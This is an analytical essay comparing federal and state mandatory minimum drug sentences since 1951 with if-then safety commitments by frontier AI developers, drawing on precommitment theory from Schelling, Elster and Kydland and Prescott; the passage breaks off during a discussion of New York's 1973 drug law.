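# Mandatory minimum sentences and binding safety rules for AI developers: how rules made in advance last, bend and are undone

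## What it means to bind a future decision-maker

A mandatory minimum sentence is a prison term that a legislature fixes in advance. Once a court finds certain facts, such as the sale of more than a given weight of a drug, the judge must impose at least that term and may usually impose a longer one. The law takes away part of the judge's discretion, the power to decide a case on its own facts when it arises. Congress and the state legislatures passed many such laws in the twentieth century, including the federal drug law of 1986, and have since repealed or loosened a good number.

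In an if-then commitment, a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general AI models) promises that if a model reaches a stated capability, stated safeguards will already be in place. In the main example in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024), the capability is coaching a malicious novice, with perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, to a better than 10 percent chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get that help, and must store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not release or even store the model, which probably means pausing development as the warning signs appear. Anthropic's policy contained such a promise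 to pause. Karnofsky helped to develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, and discloses being married to Anthropic's president and having a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Mandatory minimum sentences and binding safety rules for AI developers are both forms of precommitment, in which someone acts now to remove a later choice or make it harder. The theory of precommitment comes mostly from economics and political philosophy.

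### Tying one's own hands

*Ulysses Revisited*, a chapter by the political theorist Jon Elster, treats precommitment as an exception to the usual presumption that more options are better than fewer. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives an example in which a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer wants to pay $16,000 but can't convince the seller just by saying so. The buyer therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000 for the house. At a price of $17,000, the buyer would now gain $3,000 on the house but lose $5,000 on the bet, and so would do better to walk away. The seller can see this and sells for $16,000.

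Schelling noticed that the device has a weak point, because the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. A contract of this sort transfers the choice to someone else, ideally someone harder to reach, rather than removing it. Public rules can work the same way, since a decision that a statute takes from one official may pass to another.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes "soft" commitment devices, which attach a penalty to an option, from "hard" ones, which remove the option, as an invading army does when it burns its boats. The house buyer's bet is soft. A mandatory minimum is close to a hard device for the judge, who cannot lawfully go lower unless an exception applies. A developer's published promise is soft, and its main penalty is damage to the company's reputation. Schelling thought reputation was a potent pledge,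 but only when an audience can see both the original position and the final outcome. A promise therefore binds a company less than it appears to if the company tests its models in private and grades the results itself.

The same essay explains why binding rules so often look arbitrary. A party that wants others to believe its threat should leave "as little room as possible for judgment or discretion", because if the limits are vague, both sides will later find reasons to let the matter drop. The terms have to depend on something visible, even when it is not what anyone cares about, as when a law punishes carrying a weapon instead of using it. The fact that brings a rule into force is its trigger, and a proxy is a measurable quantity used as a trigger in place of the thing the rule is about. Drug weight is a proxy for the gravity of a dealer's crime, and training compute, the number of arithmetic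 operations used to train a model, is a proxy for how powerful the model is. Schelling also warned that where harm builds up gradually, a response that grows with each increment is more believable than a single large one at a critical point. This warning applies to both drug minimums and capability thresholds, which tend to work by a few large steps.

### Ulysses and the rowers

The standard image of precommitment is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore his orders while the Sirens sang. The chapter on constitutions in Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) quotes Spinoza, who wrote that kings follow Ulysses when they instruct their judges to disregard even a royal command that breaks established law. On this view, a people adopts a constitution to protect itself from its own predictable mistakes.

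Elster came to doubt that self-binding is the essence of constitution-making. The historian Jens Arup Seip had objected that "in politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster (2000), in *Preface and Acknowledgments*, calls this remark too stark but nearer the truth than the idea it challenged. He points out that Ulysses, besides having himself tied to the mast, constrained his rowers by putting wax in their ears.

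Someone who makes a rule can limit their own later choices, which is self-binding, or limit other people's choices while staying free themselves. Mandatory minimums bind others. Legislators use them to restrict judges, whose leniency they may distrust, but a later legislature can ordinarily repeal the law by the same kind of vote that passed it. An AI developer's voluntary if-then commitment is self-binding, at least on its face, though the executives who sign it may be gone by the time it applies. A statute that imposes safety duties on AI developers binds others, as mandatory minimums do.

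Schelling (1982) observed in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* that nobody can make a legally enforceable promise to themselves, because the person who receives a promise can always waive it. They can only make a vow, which has no legal standing and no enforcer. A lender will pursue a debtor, but no one has a reason to check on a person who swore to do twenty push-ups before breakfast. A company's voluntary safety policy is somewhere between a vow and a contract, because it has a large audience but few readers who could go to court over a breach. Karnofsky supports such policies but does not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and thinks these commitments will need backing from outside auditors and regulation.

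Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The traditional reply, as Elster (2003) describes it in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, is that precommitment is a "cold" decision that forestalls "hot" ones. That answer works for a man under a spell, but less well for the smoker in Schelling's 1982 lectures, who arranges to pay a forfeit for every relapse and then learns of a terminal illness, or of a new and harmless tobacco. The smoker's later self is better informed. Similarly, a judge with a defendant in the courtroom knows things that the legislature could not have known, and a developer with a finished model knows more about it than the people who wrote the policy two years before. But the judge and the developer may also be under pressure that the rule-makers did not face. The case for binding them depends on whether the better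 information matters more than the pressure, and the influence of one is hard to tell from the other from outside.

### Why a good plan comes undone

Even without any weakness of will, a government with fixed aims and a sound grasp of the consequences can still want to abandon its own best plan, as Kydland and Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). Their simplest example is a flood plain where the best outcome is that nobody builds. The government announces that it will build no dams or levees there, and people would live elsewhere if they believed it. But they can see that once houses are standing, protecting them will be the sensible thing to do, so they build, and army engineers then build the levees. A law against building on the plain would have avoided the whole expense. Patents raise the same issue. Once an invention exists, everyone would gain from free copying,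 but inventors who foresaw free copying might not have bothered to invent anything.

The general result fits in two periods. Let S be the social goal, π₂ the policy in the second period, and x₁ and x₂ what people do in the first and second. A policymaker who arrives at period two treats x₁ as settled and picks the π₂ at which

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0,

where the capital X stands for the way people's decisions respond to policy. A planner at the outset has to add one more term to the left-hand side:

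∂X₁/∂π₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁].

This term is the effect of the expected later policy on what people do now, multiplied by the value of that conduct. Unless the term is zero, the best plan at the start differs from the best action later, and economists call the plan time-inconsistent. The later policymaker weighs the whole future correctly but has no reason to weigh the effect that the expectation has already had on people's conduct. Kydland and Prescott therefore insist that short-sightedness is not the cause.

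Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that the problem arises even in a society of identical households. In sentencing, it can exist alongside a conflict of aims. A mandatory minimum can have the same structure as the flood-plain case, since legislators threaten ten years to deter a crime, and once the crime has happened, the threat has failed and only the burden of carrying it out remains. But legislators also pass these laws because they think judges are too lenient, and that disagreement would exist even if nobody's preferences changed over time.

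To use invented numbers, suppose a promise to pause earns an AI developer trust worth 10 now, while pausing later will lose it business worth 15 and avoid harm worth 8. At the start, the promise is worth 10 − 15 + 8 = 3, so the company makes it. When the pause falls due, the company already has the trust, so pausing is worth 8 − 15 = −7. The company then does better to break its promise, unless doing so would lose it more than 7.

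Outsiders can make the same calculation. If they see that a breach would cost the company only 5, they have no reason to extend the 10. The company therefore benefits from facing a penalty above 7. Schelling made this point when he remarked that a corporation's "right" to be sued is its power to make a promise.

Suppose the company sees only a one-in-five chance that the pause will ever fall due. The promise is then worth 10 − (0.2 × 7) = 8.6 at the start, though the company would still lose 7 if the pause fell due. A promise looks more attractive to a company that doubts it will have to keep it. Karnofsky sees something close to this as an advantage, because people who think dangerous capabilities are far off can agree to a commitment they expect will require little more than testing.

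Suppose instead that a rival catches up and the cost of pausing rises to 20. When the time comes, pausing would leave the company 12 worse off, so a penalty of 9 would no longer be enough to make it pause. The promise would also have had a net value of −2 from the start, so a company that foresaw the rival would never have made it. A competitor clause, which lets a developer relax a commitment when rivals do not follow it, is meant for this situation, and Karnofsky accepts such clauses for early voluntary promises. But a company facing only the ordinary loss of 7 has a strong incentive to claim that a rival has raised its loss to 12.

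### Rules and standards

Precommitment usually takes the form of a rule, which lawyers contrast with a standard. "At least five years for this weight" is a rule, while "impose a sentence proportionate to the offense" and "take reasonable care before releasing a model" are standards. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, whereas whoever judges the conduct gives a standard its content afterward. Kaplow notes that this distinction is separate from how simple or complicated the law is.

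Rules typically take more effort to write than standards, because somebody has to work out the answers beforehand. Standards take more effort to use, both for people trying to work out what they may do and for the court that later judges them. People are also more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out what it requires. Rules therefore seem most worthwhile where there are many similar cases, because the effort of writing them is then spread across all of those cases. Drug prosecutions fit that description far better than frontier models do, since each developer releases only a few models a year.

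A rule also covers some cases that its purpose does not reach and misses others that it does, which lawyers call being over- and underinclusive. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued that such errors are inherent in rules. If a rule gave way whenever its purpose pointed elsewhere, it would have no effect of its own, so having a rule means accepting some wrong results. A badly placed threshold produces the same mistake in every case until somebody amends it, whereas the mistakes of judges applying a standard vary with the judge and are harder to see. An exception clause, which lets a decision-maker depart from a rule on stated grounds, restores some accuracy but weakens the commitment. In 1982, Schelling could not say how to design a way out for real emergencies that people would not also use to escape the original promise.

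### Comparing one rule with another

Laws and company policies differ too much in form for a comparison of their wording to reveal much. Five questions can be put to all of them:

1. Who binds whom? An author who binds others gives up little, and may keep the power to change the rule at will.
2. What is the trigger? It may be the thing that matters or a proxy for it, and proxies invite people to stay just under the line.
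3. Who measures it? A drug's weight comes from a laboratory and a court can hear argument about it. A model's capabilities come from tests that the developer itself often designs and runs, and Karnofsky concedes that testing will probably never fully rule out a dangerous capability.
4. Who can suspend the rule? The answer includes anyone who can decline to invoke it, whether or not the text mentions them.
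5. What does undoing it cost? A statute needs a majority in the legislature and a signature, or enough votes to override a veto. A company policy may need no more than a new version of a document, plus whatever its readers then think of the company.

The answers affect how long a rule lasts, both on paper and in use, and the two often differ. Durability on paper is how long the text survives, while durability in use is how far the rule still decides the cases it covers. For example, suppose a minimum sentence covers 1,000 defendants a year, and 900 of them receive at least the minimum in the first year. Ten years later the text is unchanged, but prosecutors charge most such defendants with something else and only 300 receive at least the minimum, so the rule's effect has fallen by two-thirds. This is circumvention, in which people avoid a rule's effect without changing its text. Repeal ends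 both kinds of durability at once, and does so in public.

Durability in use is harder to measure than durability on paper, because it requires counting the cases that the rule should have decided, including those in which nobody invoked it. There are thousands of such cases in sentencing. An if-then commitment has none until a model reaches its trigger, and until then its survival on paper is weak evidence that it would hold.

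## Federal drug minimums from 1951 to 2026

Congress has introduced mandatory minimums for drug crimes twice, in 1951 and 1986. It repealed nearly all of the first set in 1970. The second set is still in force, although Congress has softened parts of it and extended others. Minimums for some other federal crimes date from the country's early days, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *An Overview of Mandatory Minimum Penalties in the Federal Criminal Justice System* (2017). The commission, which Congress created in 1984 to write sentencing guidelines for federal judges, also publishes statistics on their sentences.

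### The Boggs Act and the Narcotic Control Act

The Boggs Act of November 1951 set a prison term of two to five years for a first drug conviction, five to ten years for a second, and ten to twenty years for any after that. Judges could still suspend the sentence or grant probation, but only for a first conviction. The same terms applied to marijuana and heroin, and to possession and sale.

Hale Boggs, the Louisiana congressman who sponsored the bill, cited rising addiction among the young. The federal hospital for addicts in Lexington, Kentucky, had 3 patients under 21 in the first half of 1946 and 766 in the first half of 1950. Harry Anslinger, head of the Federal Bureau of Narcotics, told Congress that "short sentences do not deter" and that a five-year minimum for second offenders would "just about dry up the traffic." Bonnie and Whitebread, in *The Forbidden Fruit and the Tree of Knowledge*,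 report that Boggs and his allies also thought some federal judges had been lax. The National Commission on Marihuana and Drug Abuse's *History of Marihuana Legislation* concludes that Congress aimed the Act largely at federal judges.

Emanuel Celler, a congressman from New York, objected that young addicts would go to prison for years because no judge could spare them. Representative Jenkins, who supported the bill, replied that enforcement officers "will always have sympathy for the unfortunate consumer" and would not drag high school students into court. Boggs agreed that the bill was not meant for teenagers caught with drugs, but said distinguishing possession from peddling would invite abuse. So the bill's supporters did not expect it to be enforced against everyone it covered. They wanted to take discretion away from judges but were content to leave it with the police and prosecutors.

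Judges made no concerted effort to stop the bill. By 1954, the director of the federal Bureau of Prisons had stirred the judges of the Fifth Circuit, which included Boggs's state, to act, and they eventually recommended removing the minimums. But seventeen states and the Territory of Alaska had moved the other way, passing "little Boggs Acts" by 1953.

Boggs proposed a harsher bill in 1956. The House Committee on Ways and Means' report on the bill, *Narcotic Control Act of 1956* (1956), credited the 1951 law with raising the average narcotics sentence from 18 months to 43 and with reducing federal and state narcotics arrests from 23,627 in 1953 to 19,489 in 1954. The rise in sentences is good evidence that the minimums were changing what federal judges did. The fall in arrests is much weaker evidence that the drug trade shrank, since arrests also depend on police effort.

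The same report described how dealers had adapted to the Boggs Act, which reserved its heaviest terms for people with an earlier drug conviction. Experienced traffickers had moved into the background and recruited young men with no drug convictions to do the selling. First offenders under the drug laws now made up 80 percent of those convicted, though most of them had records for other crimes.

The committee responded by raising the minimum for a first sale. Under the Narcotic Control Act of 1956, a seller faced at least five years for a first offense and ten for a second, and an adult who sold to a minor faced at least ten. The minimums for possession stayed at two, five and ten years. Only people convicted of possession for the first time could still receive probation or parole.

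The deputy commissioner of the Bureau of Narcotics had suggested in the mid-1950s that heavier penalties might lead grand juries not to indict and trial juries not to convict. Michigan had passed a similar law in 1952, with a 20-year minimum for selling drugs. Between 1952 and 1956, Detroit prosecutors charged 476 people with sale, and courts convicted 12 of them (2.5 percent) of that offense. Most of the others pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, such as possession or addiction. Averaged over all 476 people charged, the 20-year minimums for the 12 convicted of sale come to about six months each (12 × 20 ÷ 476 = 0.5 years).

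The Detroit minimum was ten times as long as the two years that federal law then required for a first offense, so everyone in the courthouse had a stronger reason to avoid it. Federal sentences grew longer after 1951, which suggests that the federal minimums had more effect. But nobody could have learned from reading Michigan's statutes that courts in the state's largest city had almost stopped applying the sale minimum.

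### The repeal of 1970

The committee had told the House in 1956 that its bill might nearly eliminate the illicit drug traffic. Instead, state arrests for narcotics and marijuana rose from 9,863 in 1958 to 162,177 in 1968, according to the *Statement of Attorney General John N. Mitchell* (Mitchell, 1969). People under 21 made up 15 percent of those arrested in 1958 and 57 percent in 1968. Much of the increase in arrests came from marijuana, which carried the same minimums as heroin.

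John Mitchell, President Nixon's attorney general, pointed out to the Senate that a first sale of marijuana carried at least five years in prison with no possibility of probation, while a first sale of LSD carried no minimum and a maximum of five years. Doctors considered LSD much more dangerous. A second marijuana sale carried at least ten years, which was the maximum for manslaughter. The difference between the two drugs arose without anyone deciding that marijuana was worse, because Congress had set the marijuana terms in the 1950s and later controlled newer drugs through a separate body of law with different penalties.

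Mitchell said he favored sentences that would deter crime but leave judges enough flexibility to fit them to the offender. The administration kept most of the existing penalties in its own bill, however, and invited Congress to consider alternatives. The Senate committee went further and removed almost all the minimums. It wrote in its December 1969 report that longer sentences had not reduced drug crime as expected, that mandatory terms hampered rehabilitation and intruded on the work of judges, and that severe marijuana laws had helped alienate young people from the government. The Senate passed its version 82 to 0, and the Department of Justice (1970) urged the House in testimony to act promptly.

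The House report of September 1970 also said that when the penalty seemed out of proportion to the offense, prosecutors were reluctant to bring charges and convictions were harder to obtain. If so, a severe minimum could make punishment less certain. Supporters of minimums had reason to take this argument seriously, because they had hoped to make punishment more certain.

George H. W. Bush, then a congressman from Texas, supported the repeal and told the House that it would produce more convictions where they were warranted and fewer disproportionate sentences. Gerald Ford, who led the House Republicans, praised the bill's more flexible penalties in an October 1970 speech held by the Ford Library. Nixon signed the bill on October 27. It kept a minimum for people who ran large continuing drug enterprises, described in the Senate report as "a special class of professional criminals."

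Distrust of judges soon returned. Before leaving office in 1974, Nixon promised to propose minimums to Congress for first-time traffickers. He cited Justice Department studies in which more than a quarter of convicted traffickers served no time. Congress did not restore the general drug minimums for another decade.

### The return in 1986

By the 1980s many legislators no longer believed that prisons could rehabilitate people or that parole boards could tell who was ready for release. The Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 abolished parole for new federal sentences and required the new Sentencing Commission to write binding guidelines. Congress could have left drug penalties to the commission, but it passed its own minimums before the guidelines were finished.

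The immediate causes were crack, a smokable form of cocaine sold cheaply in small amounts, and the death of Len Bias, a University of Maryland basketball player. Bias died of a cocaine overdose in June 1986, two days after the Boston Celtics chose him second in the professional draft. Newspapers across the country reported that he had probably smoked the drug, and senators mentioned his death 11 times at a July hearing on crack. A teammate testified a year later that they had snorted powder cocaine. Bennett, a federal judge who had sentenced more than 4,000 people, accuses Congress in *A Slow Motion Lynching?* (2014) of exploiting the death and passing the law without hearings or fact-finding.

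Work on the sentencing provisions began in August 1986, and President Reagan signed the Anti-Drug Abuse Act on October 27, sixteen years after Nixon signed the repeal. No committee reported on the act's main provisions. Senator Mathias complained that "none of us has had an adequate opportunity to study this enormous package."

The Act set a five-year minimum for what its drafters called serious traffickers and a ten-year minimum for major ones, using the weight of the drug as a proxy for a person's place in the trade. Robert Byrd, the Senate Democratic leader, explained that kingpins could be recognized by the amounts they dealt in. A House subcommittee had told its staff to ask drug agents and prosecutors what quantities a high-level dealer would control. For crack, the subcommittee settled on 20 grams for the five-year minimum and 100 grams for the ten-year.

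The Senate reduced the trigger weights for crack to 5 and 50 grams. The weights for powder cocaine were 500 and 5,000 grams, so a gram of crack counted as much as 100 grams of powder. Other bills that year had used ratios of 50 to 1 and 20 to 1, and the record of the debates contains no discussion of why 100 to 1 was right. Senator Lawton Chiles justified the lower crack weights by saying the drug was especially deadly. But if 20 grams had been a reasonable sign of a mid-level dealer, 5 grams could not be, however dangerous the drug was. Congress was now using a single number to measure both the seller's role and the drug's harm.

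In 1988 Congress further weakened the link between drug weight and a defendant's role by extending the minimums to conspiracies. A courier could then face a term based on the quantity sold by a whole organization. Over the Justice Department's objection, Congress also set a five-year minimum for simple possession of more than 5 grams of crack. Simple possession of any other drug carried a maximum of one year for a first offense.

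### The case for minimums and the critics' reply

*Reconsidering Mandatory Minimum Sentences* (Larkin and Bernick, 2014), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, sets out the arguments for and against mandatory minimums. Supporters first argue that the legislature should decide how much punishment a crime deserves. This is a moral judgment, they say, and opinions will vary in a country of 300 million people with hundreds of federal judges. An elected legislature can settle the matter in public and answer for its decision. Under the older system, a judge announced a term and a parole board later decided, out of public view, how much of it the prisoner would serve.

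Minimums are also supposed to make sentencing equal, since the same floor applies in every courtroom. This argument became stronger after *United States v. Booker* (2005), in which the Supreme Court made the sentencing guidelines advisory. The Justice Department complained that sentencing for crimes without minimums had become largely unconstrained.

Critics reply that unequal treatment persists under minimums, but that prosecutors now make the decisions behind it at an earlier stage. They choose whether to charge an offense that carries a minimum and whether to drop the charge in a plea bargain, and in practice no court reviews these choices. Critics also point out that giving the same sentence to people who are not alike can be unjust. In one case, a mother of four with no criminal record took $100 from a stranger to mail a package. She did not know that it held 232 grams of crack. Because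 of what she had mailed, she received a ten-year minimum meant for major traffickers, although the judge thought the sentence irrational.

The argument from deterrence depends partly on how rarely the police catch drug sellers. If they catch one seller in ten and courts impose two and a half years, the average punishment per seller is three months. It would be the same if the police caught one in twenty and courts imposed five years. A long fixed term therefore seems to deter as much with half the policing. It also keeps the offender off the street for longer.

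The calculation assumes that a potential seller weighs a doubled sentence as heavily as a doubled chance of being caught. Critics say people respond much more to the chance than to the length. The criminologist Michael Tonry, whom Larkin and Bernick quote, concluded from the research that mandatory penalties have either no demonstrable additional deterrent effect or one that quickly wears off. Imprisoning a street seller also does little to reduce sales if someone else takes over the corner. Supporters point to the large fall in crime since the 1980s, but crime in the 1990s fell in every category, including many that the new minimums did not cover, so the timing alone is a poor reason to credit them.

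Prosecutors value minimums most as leverage. A low-level dealer facing ten years has a strong reason to testify against a supplier in return for a shorter sentence, and supporters say that the minimums, together with the sentencing guidelines, have brought more accomplice testimony in organized-crime cases. Critics answer that defendants facing minimums cooperate at about the same rate as federal defendants in general. They add that the people with the most information to offer are often near the top of a drug operation, so the reductions may go to more serious offenders while their couriers serve the full term.

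Leverage is also in tension with the other arguments for minimums. It works only because the prosecutor can offer to lift the minimum, and each bargain makes punishment less certain and less equal. Supporters can reasonably accept some loss of certainty in return for convicting people higher up in the drug trade, but they cannot claim the full benefit of both leverage and certainty.

Much of the outrage over mandatory minimums is about their length. Supporters argue that nobody would protest against a mandatory 30 days for possessing heroin, so critics must object to long sentences rather than mandatory ones. But the two are connected, because any fixed trigger creates a sharp jump in punishment. A person with 0.9 gram of LSD may spend little time in prison, while another fraction of a gram brings five years. If the minimum were 30 days, the exact threshold would hardly matter. Longer minimums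 need more accurate triggers, and drug weight was never an accurate measure of a dealer's importance.

### The retreat, and new minimums for fentanyl

Under the 1986 Act, a judge could go below the minimum only if the government told the court that the defendant had given substantial assistance against others. In 1994 Congress added the safety valve, an exception that judges can apply without the prosecutor's agreement. It was open to defendants with little or no criminal record who had not used violence or a weapon, caused death or serious injury, or led others in the crime. They also had to tell the government truthfully everything they knew about the offense, even if none of it was useful.

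The Fair Sentencing Act of 2010 raised the crack triggers from 5 and 50 grams to 28 and 280, which reduced the ratio to powder from 100 to 1 to about 18 to 1. It also abolished the five-year minimum for possessing crack. In the following years an unusual number of crack cases involved weights just above 280 grams. The other triggers stayed where they were, including the 5 grams of pure methamphetamine that bring a five-year minimum. As the U.S. Sentencing Commission set them out in 2017, the main ones were:

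| Drug | Five-year minimum | Ten-year minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Crack cocaine | 28 g | 280 g |
| Powder cocaine | 500 g | 5 kg |
| Heroin | 100 g | 1 kg |
| Methamphetamine, pure | 5 g | 50 g |
| Methamphetamine, mixture | 50 g | 500 g |
| Marijuana | 100 kg | 1,000 kg |

The 2010 Act did not apply to people already sentenced. The First Step Act of 2018 let many of them ask for a shorter term. It also shortened the minimums for repeat offenders in the ten-year tier, from 20 years to 15 after one serious earlier conviction, and from life to 25 years after two. The 2018 Act extended the safety valve to people with somewhat longer criminal records. Congress has not gone as far as the Justice Safety Valve Act, a 2013 bill that would have let judges go below any federal minimum to avoid an unjust sentence.

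The wording of the 2018 exception led to a dispute that reached the Supreme Court. The federal guidelines give points for past crimes, mostly according to the length of the sentence. Under the First Step Act, a defendant qualifies for the safety valve only if he or she "does not have" more than four points (leaving out the most minor offenses), a past three-point offense, "and" a past two-point violent offense. Defendants argued that the "and" disqualified only people with all three. In *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024), the Court held by six votes to three that any one of them disqualifies a defendant. A single past prison sentence of more than 13 months can therefore rule someone out, unless it is too old to count. The ruling left fewer people eligible than many lower courts had thought, although the text of the exception had not changed since 2018.

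Congress extended the minimums again in July 2025 with the HALT Fentanyl Act, which permanently placed fentanyl-related substances, chemical relatives of the opioid fentanyl, under the strictest federal controls. Ten grams of a mixture containing one of them now brings at least five years in prison, and 100 grams at least ten. The law defines these substances by their chemical structure, so it can cover compounds that no chemist has made yet. LSD escaped the minimums in the 1960s because Congress had written them for a list of older drugs. The broad definition avoids that problem, but it also sets the penalty for a compound before anyone knows how harmful it is.

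Congress passed the fentanyl law when minimums in general were unpopular. An article in the January 2026 issue of Deseret News's magazine cites a 2024 poll in which 70 percent of American voters, and 60 percent of Republicans, favored abolishing them. As in 1986, fear of a new drug influenced Congress more than general opinion about sentencing did.

### What the minimums now decide

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Mandatory Minimum Penalties*, an annual fact sheet, shows how many federal sentences the minimums still control. It covers all crimes, but drug trafficking accounts for about two-thirds of the cases that carry a minimum. The table compares the figures for fiscal 2025, which ended in September 2025, with the Commission's figures for 2024 and 2023.

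| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 64,124 | 61,678 | 66,662 |
| Cases carrying a minimum | 17,080 | 14,964 | 13,926 |
| As a share of all cases | 26.6% | 24.3% | 21% |
| Share of these relieved of the minimum | 40.9% | 37.0% | 33% |
| Share of all people sentenced who remained subject to a minimum | 16.3% | 15.9% | 15% |
| Drug cases | 18,818 | 17,858 | 16,073 |
| Share of drug cases carrying a minimum | 64.7% | 57.2% | 58% |

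The share of cases carrying a mandatory minimum fell by almost six percentage points in two years. Based on the figures, the decline in one year seems to have come from courts handling fewer of the crimes that carry a minimum, and the decline in the other from prosecutors charging the same crimes differently.

The share of cases carrying a minimum fell by 2.4 percentage points from 2023 to 2024. About 2.2 points of that came from drug cases, where the share with a minimum fell by 7.5 points. Drug cases made up 29 percent of the total in both years, and about 11 percent of other cases carried a minimum in both. The most likely reason for the fall is a change in charging, since the Justice Department had adopted a policy in December 2022 telling prosecutors to use minimums more sparingly in drug cases.

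From 2024 to 2025, by contrast, the share of drug cases with a minimum barely moved, but drug cases fell from 29 percent of all cases to 24 percent. If drug cases and other cases had each kept their 2024 rates, this shift would have lowered the overall share of cases with a minimum from 24.3 percent to 22.0 percent, about two-thirds of the actual fall. Most of the rest came from a similar shift among non-drug cases, which grew by nearly 7,000 with no increase in the number carrying a minimum. Firearms, sex and identity-theft cases were all roughly level, so the growth probably came from immigration prosecutions, which seldom carry a minimum. The fall in 2025 is therefore weak evidence that prosecutors or judges had turned against minimums.

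Relief also became less common, and nearly all of the decline came from the safety valve. It gave relief to 27 percent of people convicted under a minimum in 2023 and 19 percent in 2025, including those who also earned relief by assisting the government. The share who earned relief through assistance fell only from about 21 percent to 20. *Pulsifer*, decided halfway through fiscal 2024, probably contributed to the decline. But prosecutors may also have stopped charging minimums against the least serious offenders, which would have left a group less likely to qualify. The annual totals don't show how much of the decline came from each.

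The same pattern appears over a longer period. In fiscal 2010, 27.2 percent of people sentenced had a conviction that carried a minimum, and 46.7 percent of those received relief. By 2016 the figures were 21.9 percent and 38.7 percent. Multiplying the share with such a conviction by the share of those who got no relief shows that the minimum bound about 14.5 percent of everyone sentenced in 2010 and 13.4 percent in 2016. The commission's figure for 2025 is 15 percent. (The same multiplication for 2025 gives 14 percent, probably because the commission leaves out cases with incomplete records.) By this measure, the minimums have lost little of their durability in use since 2010. Prosecutors now obtain fewer convictions that carry a minimum, but a larger share of the people with those convictions have to serve it.

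## New York, Massachusetts and Michigan: three laws written to prevent evasion

In the 1950s, Detroit's courts all but nullified a 20-year minimum for drug sales by letting most defendants plead guilty to other offenses. When New York, Massachusetts and Michigan introduced new mandatory sentences in the 1970s, officials in each state expected similar evasion and tried to prevent it. Researchers then tracked what happened to the cases at each stage from arrest to sentence.

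### The exits each state closed

Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, proposed in January 1973 that selling hard drugs should carry a mandatory life sentence, as The Nation's *Rockefeller's Drug Law* recounts. The legislature passed a version with graded penalties, which took effect that September. Someone who sold an ounce of heroin faced a life sentence with no parole for at least 15 years. A street dealer who sold less than an eighth of an ounce, a class A-III felony, also faced a maximum of life, but the parole board could release the dealer after a minimum term. The judge set that minimum, from one year to eight years and four months. Parole then lasted for life.

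The legislature also restricted plea bargaining. A defendant indicted for an A-III felony could not plead guilty to anything less, and bigger dealers could plead down to A-III but no further. Anyone convicted after being indicted for selling heroin therefore had to go to prison, except for some informants and, because of an ambiguity in the text, some defendants aged 16 to 18. The state paid for 49 new judges to handle the extra work, 31 of them in New York City.

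The Massachusetts law was milder but more rigid. Known as Bartley-Fox, it took effect in April 1975 and required exactly one year in jail for carrying a gun without a license, a sentence judges could already impose. The law ruled out probation, suspended sentences and parole. Judges also could no longer informally spare a guilty defendant by continuing the case without a finding, in the expectation of dismissing it later, or by "filing" it, which meant leaving it open permanently. J. John Fox, the retired judge who conceived the law, wanted to stop what he saw as judges' growing leniency. Police and prosecutors could still choose the charge.

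From January 1977, Michigan law added two years in prison to the sentence of anyone who had a gun while committing a felony. Billboards and bumper stickers announced that "One With a Gun Gets You Two." The statute did not restrict plea bargaining, but the prosecutor of Wayne County, which includes Detroit, forbade his staff to bargain in any case the law covered (Heumann and Loftin, *Mandatory Sentencing and the Abolition of Plea Bargaining*, 1979).

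### New York: more prison per conviction, fewer convictions

*The Nation's Toughest Drug Law* (1978), by the Joint Committee on New York Drug Law Evaluation, is the fullest study of the three. New York City's bar association and a private foundation, the Drug Abuse Council, set up the committee soon after the law took effect. Its staff compared drug cases under the old law, in 1972 and 1973, with cases up to June 1976, just before the legislature relaxed the plea rules. They also interviewed officials and looked for changes in heroin use.

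| | Old law | First half of 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Indictments per 100 felony drug arrests | 39 | 25 |
| Convictions per 100 indictments decided | 86 | 80 |
| Prison or jail terms per 100 convictions | 33 | 55 |
| Prison or jail terms per 100 arrests | 11 | 11 |

The last row is the product of the other three. Out of 1,000 people arrested under the old law, grand juries indicted 390, courts convicted about 335 of those, and about 111 went to prison or jail. In early 1976, 1,000 arrests led to 250 indictments, 200 convictions and 110 terms of imprisonment. The chance of imprisonment after conviction had risen by two-thirds, but the chance of conviction after arrest had fallen by two-fifths, so the chance of imprisonment after arrest stayed at about 11%.

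It is tempting to read this as a story of prosecutors quietly rescuing people from the new law, but the committee did not think so. Indictments had fallen by a comparable amount in other felony cases. The plea limits applied only after indictment, so prosecutors could have bargained beforehand, and in general they did not. (The special narcotics prosecutor in Manhattan began to do so in early 1976, offering misdemeanor pleas in exchange for at least six months in jail.)

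If indictments would have fallen anyway, the old rate of 11 percent is the wrong baseline. With 25 indictments per 100 arrests and the old rates of conviction and imprisonment, only about 7 percent of those arrested would have gone to prison or jail (0.25 × 0.86 × 0.33). Against that baseline, the law raised the risk by about half, and the unrelated fall in indictments hid the increase. This may overstate the law's effect, because New York City's judges were also sending more people to prison for non-drug felonies. The figures show that an arrested dealer was no more likely to go to prison or jail than before, but they cannot show how much of that was due to evasion.

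Judges used the discretion they still had. About half of the drug convictions after 1973 were for lesser felonies that carried no minimum, and the share of these that led to prison or jail fell from 32 percent to 21 percent. For class A felonies, the share rose to over 80 percent, from 66 percent for similar crimes under the old law.

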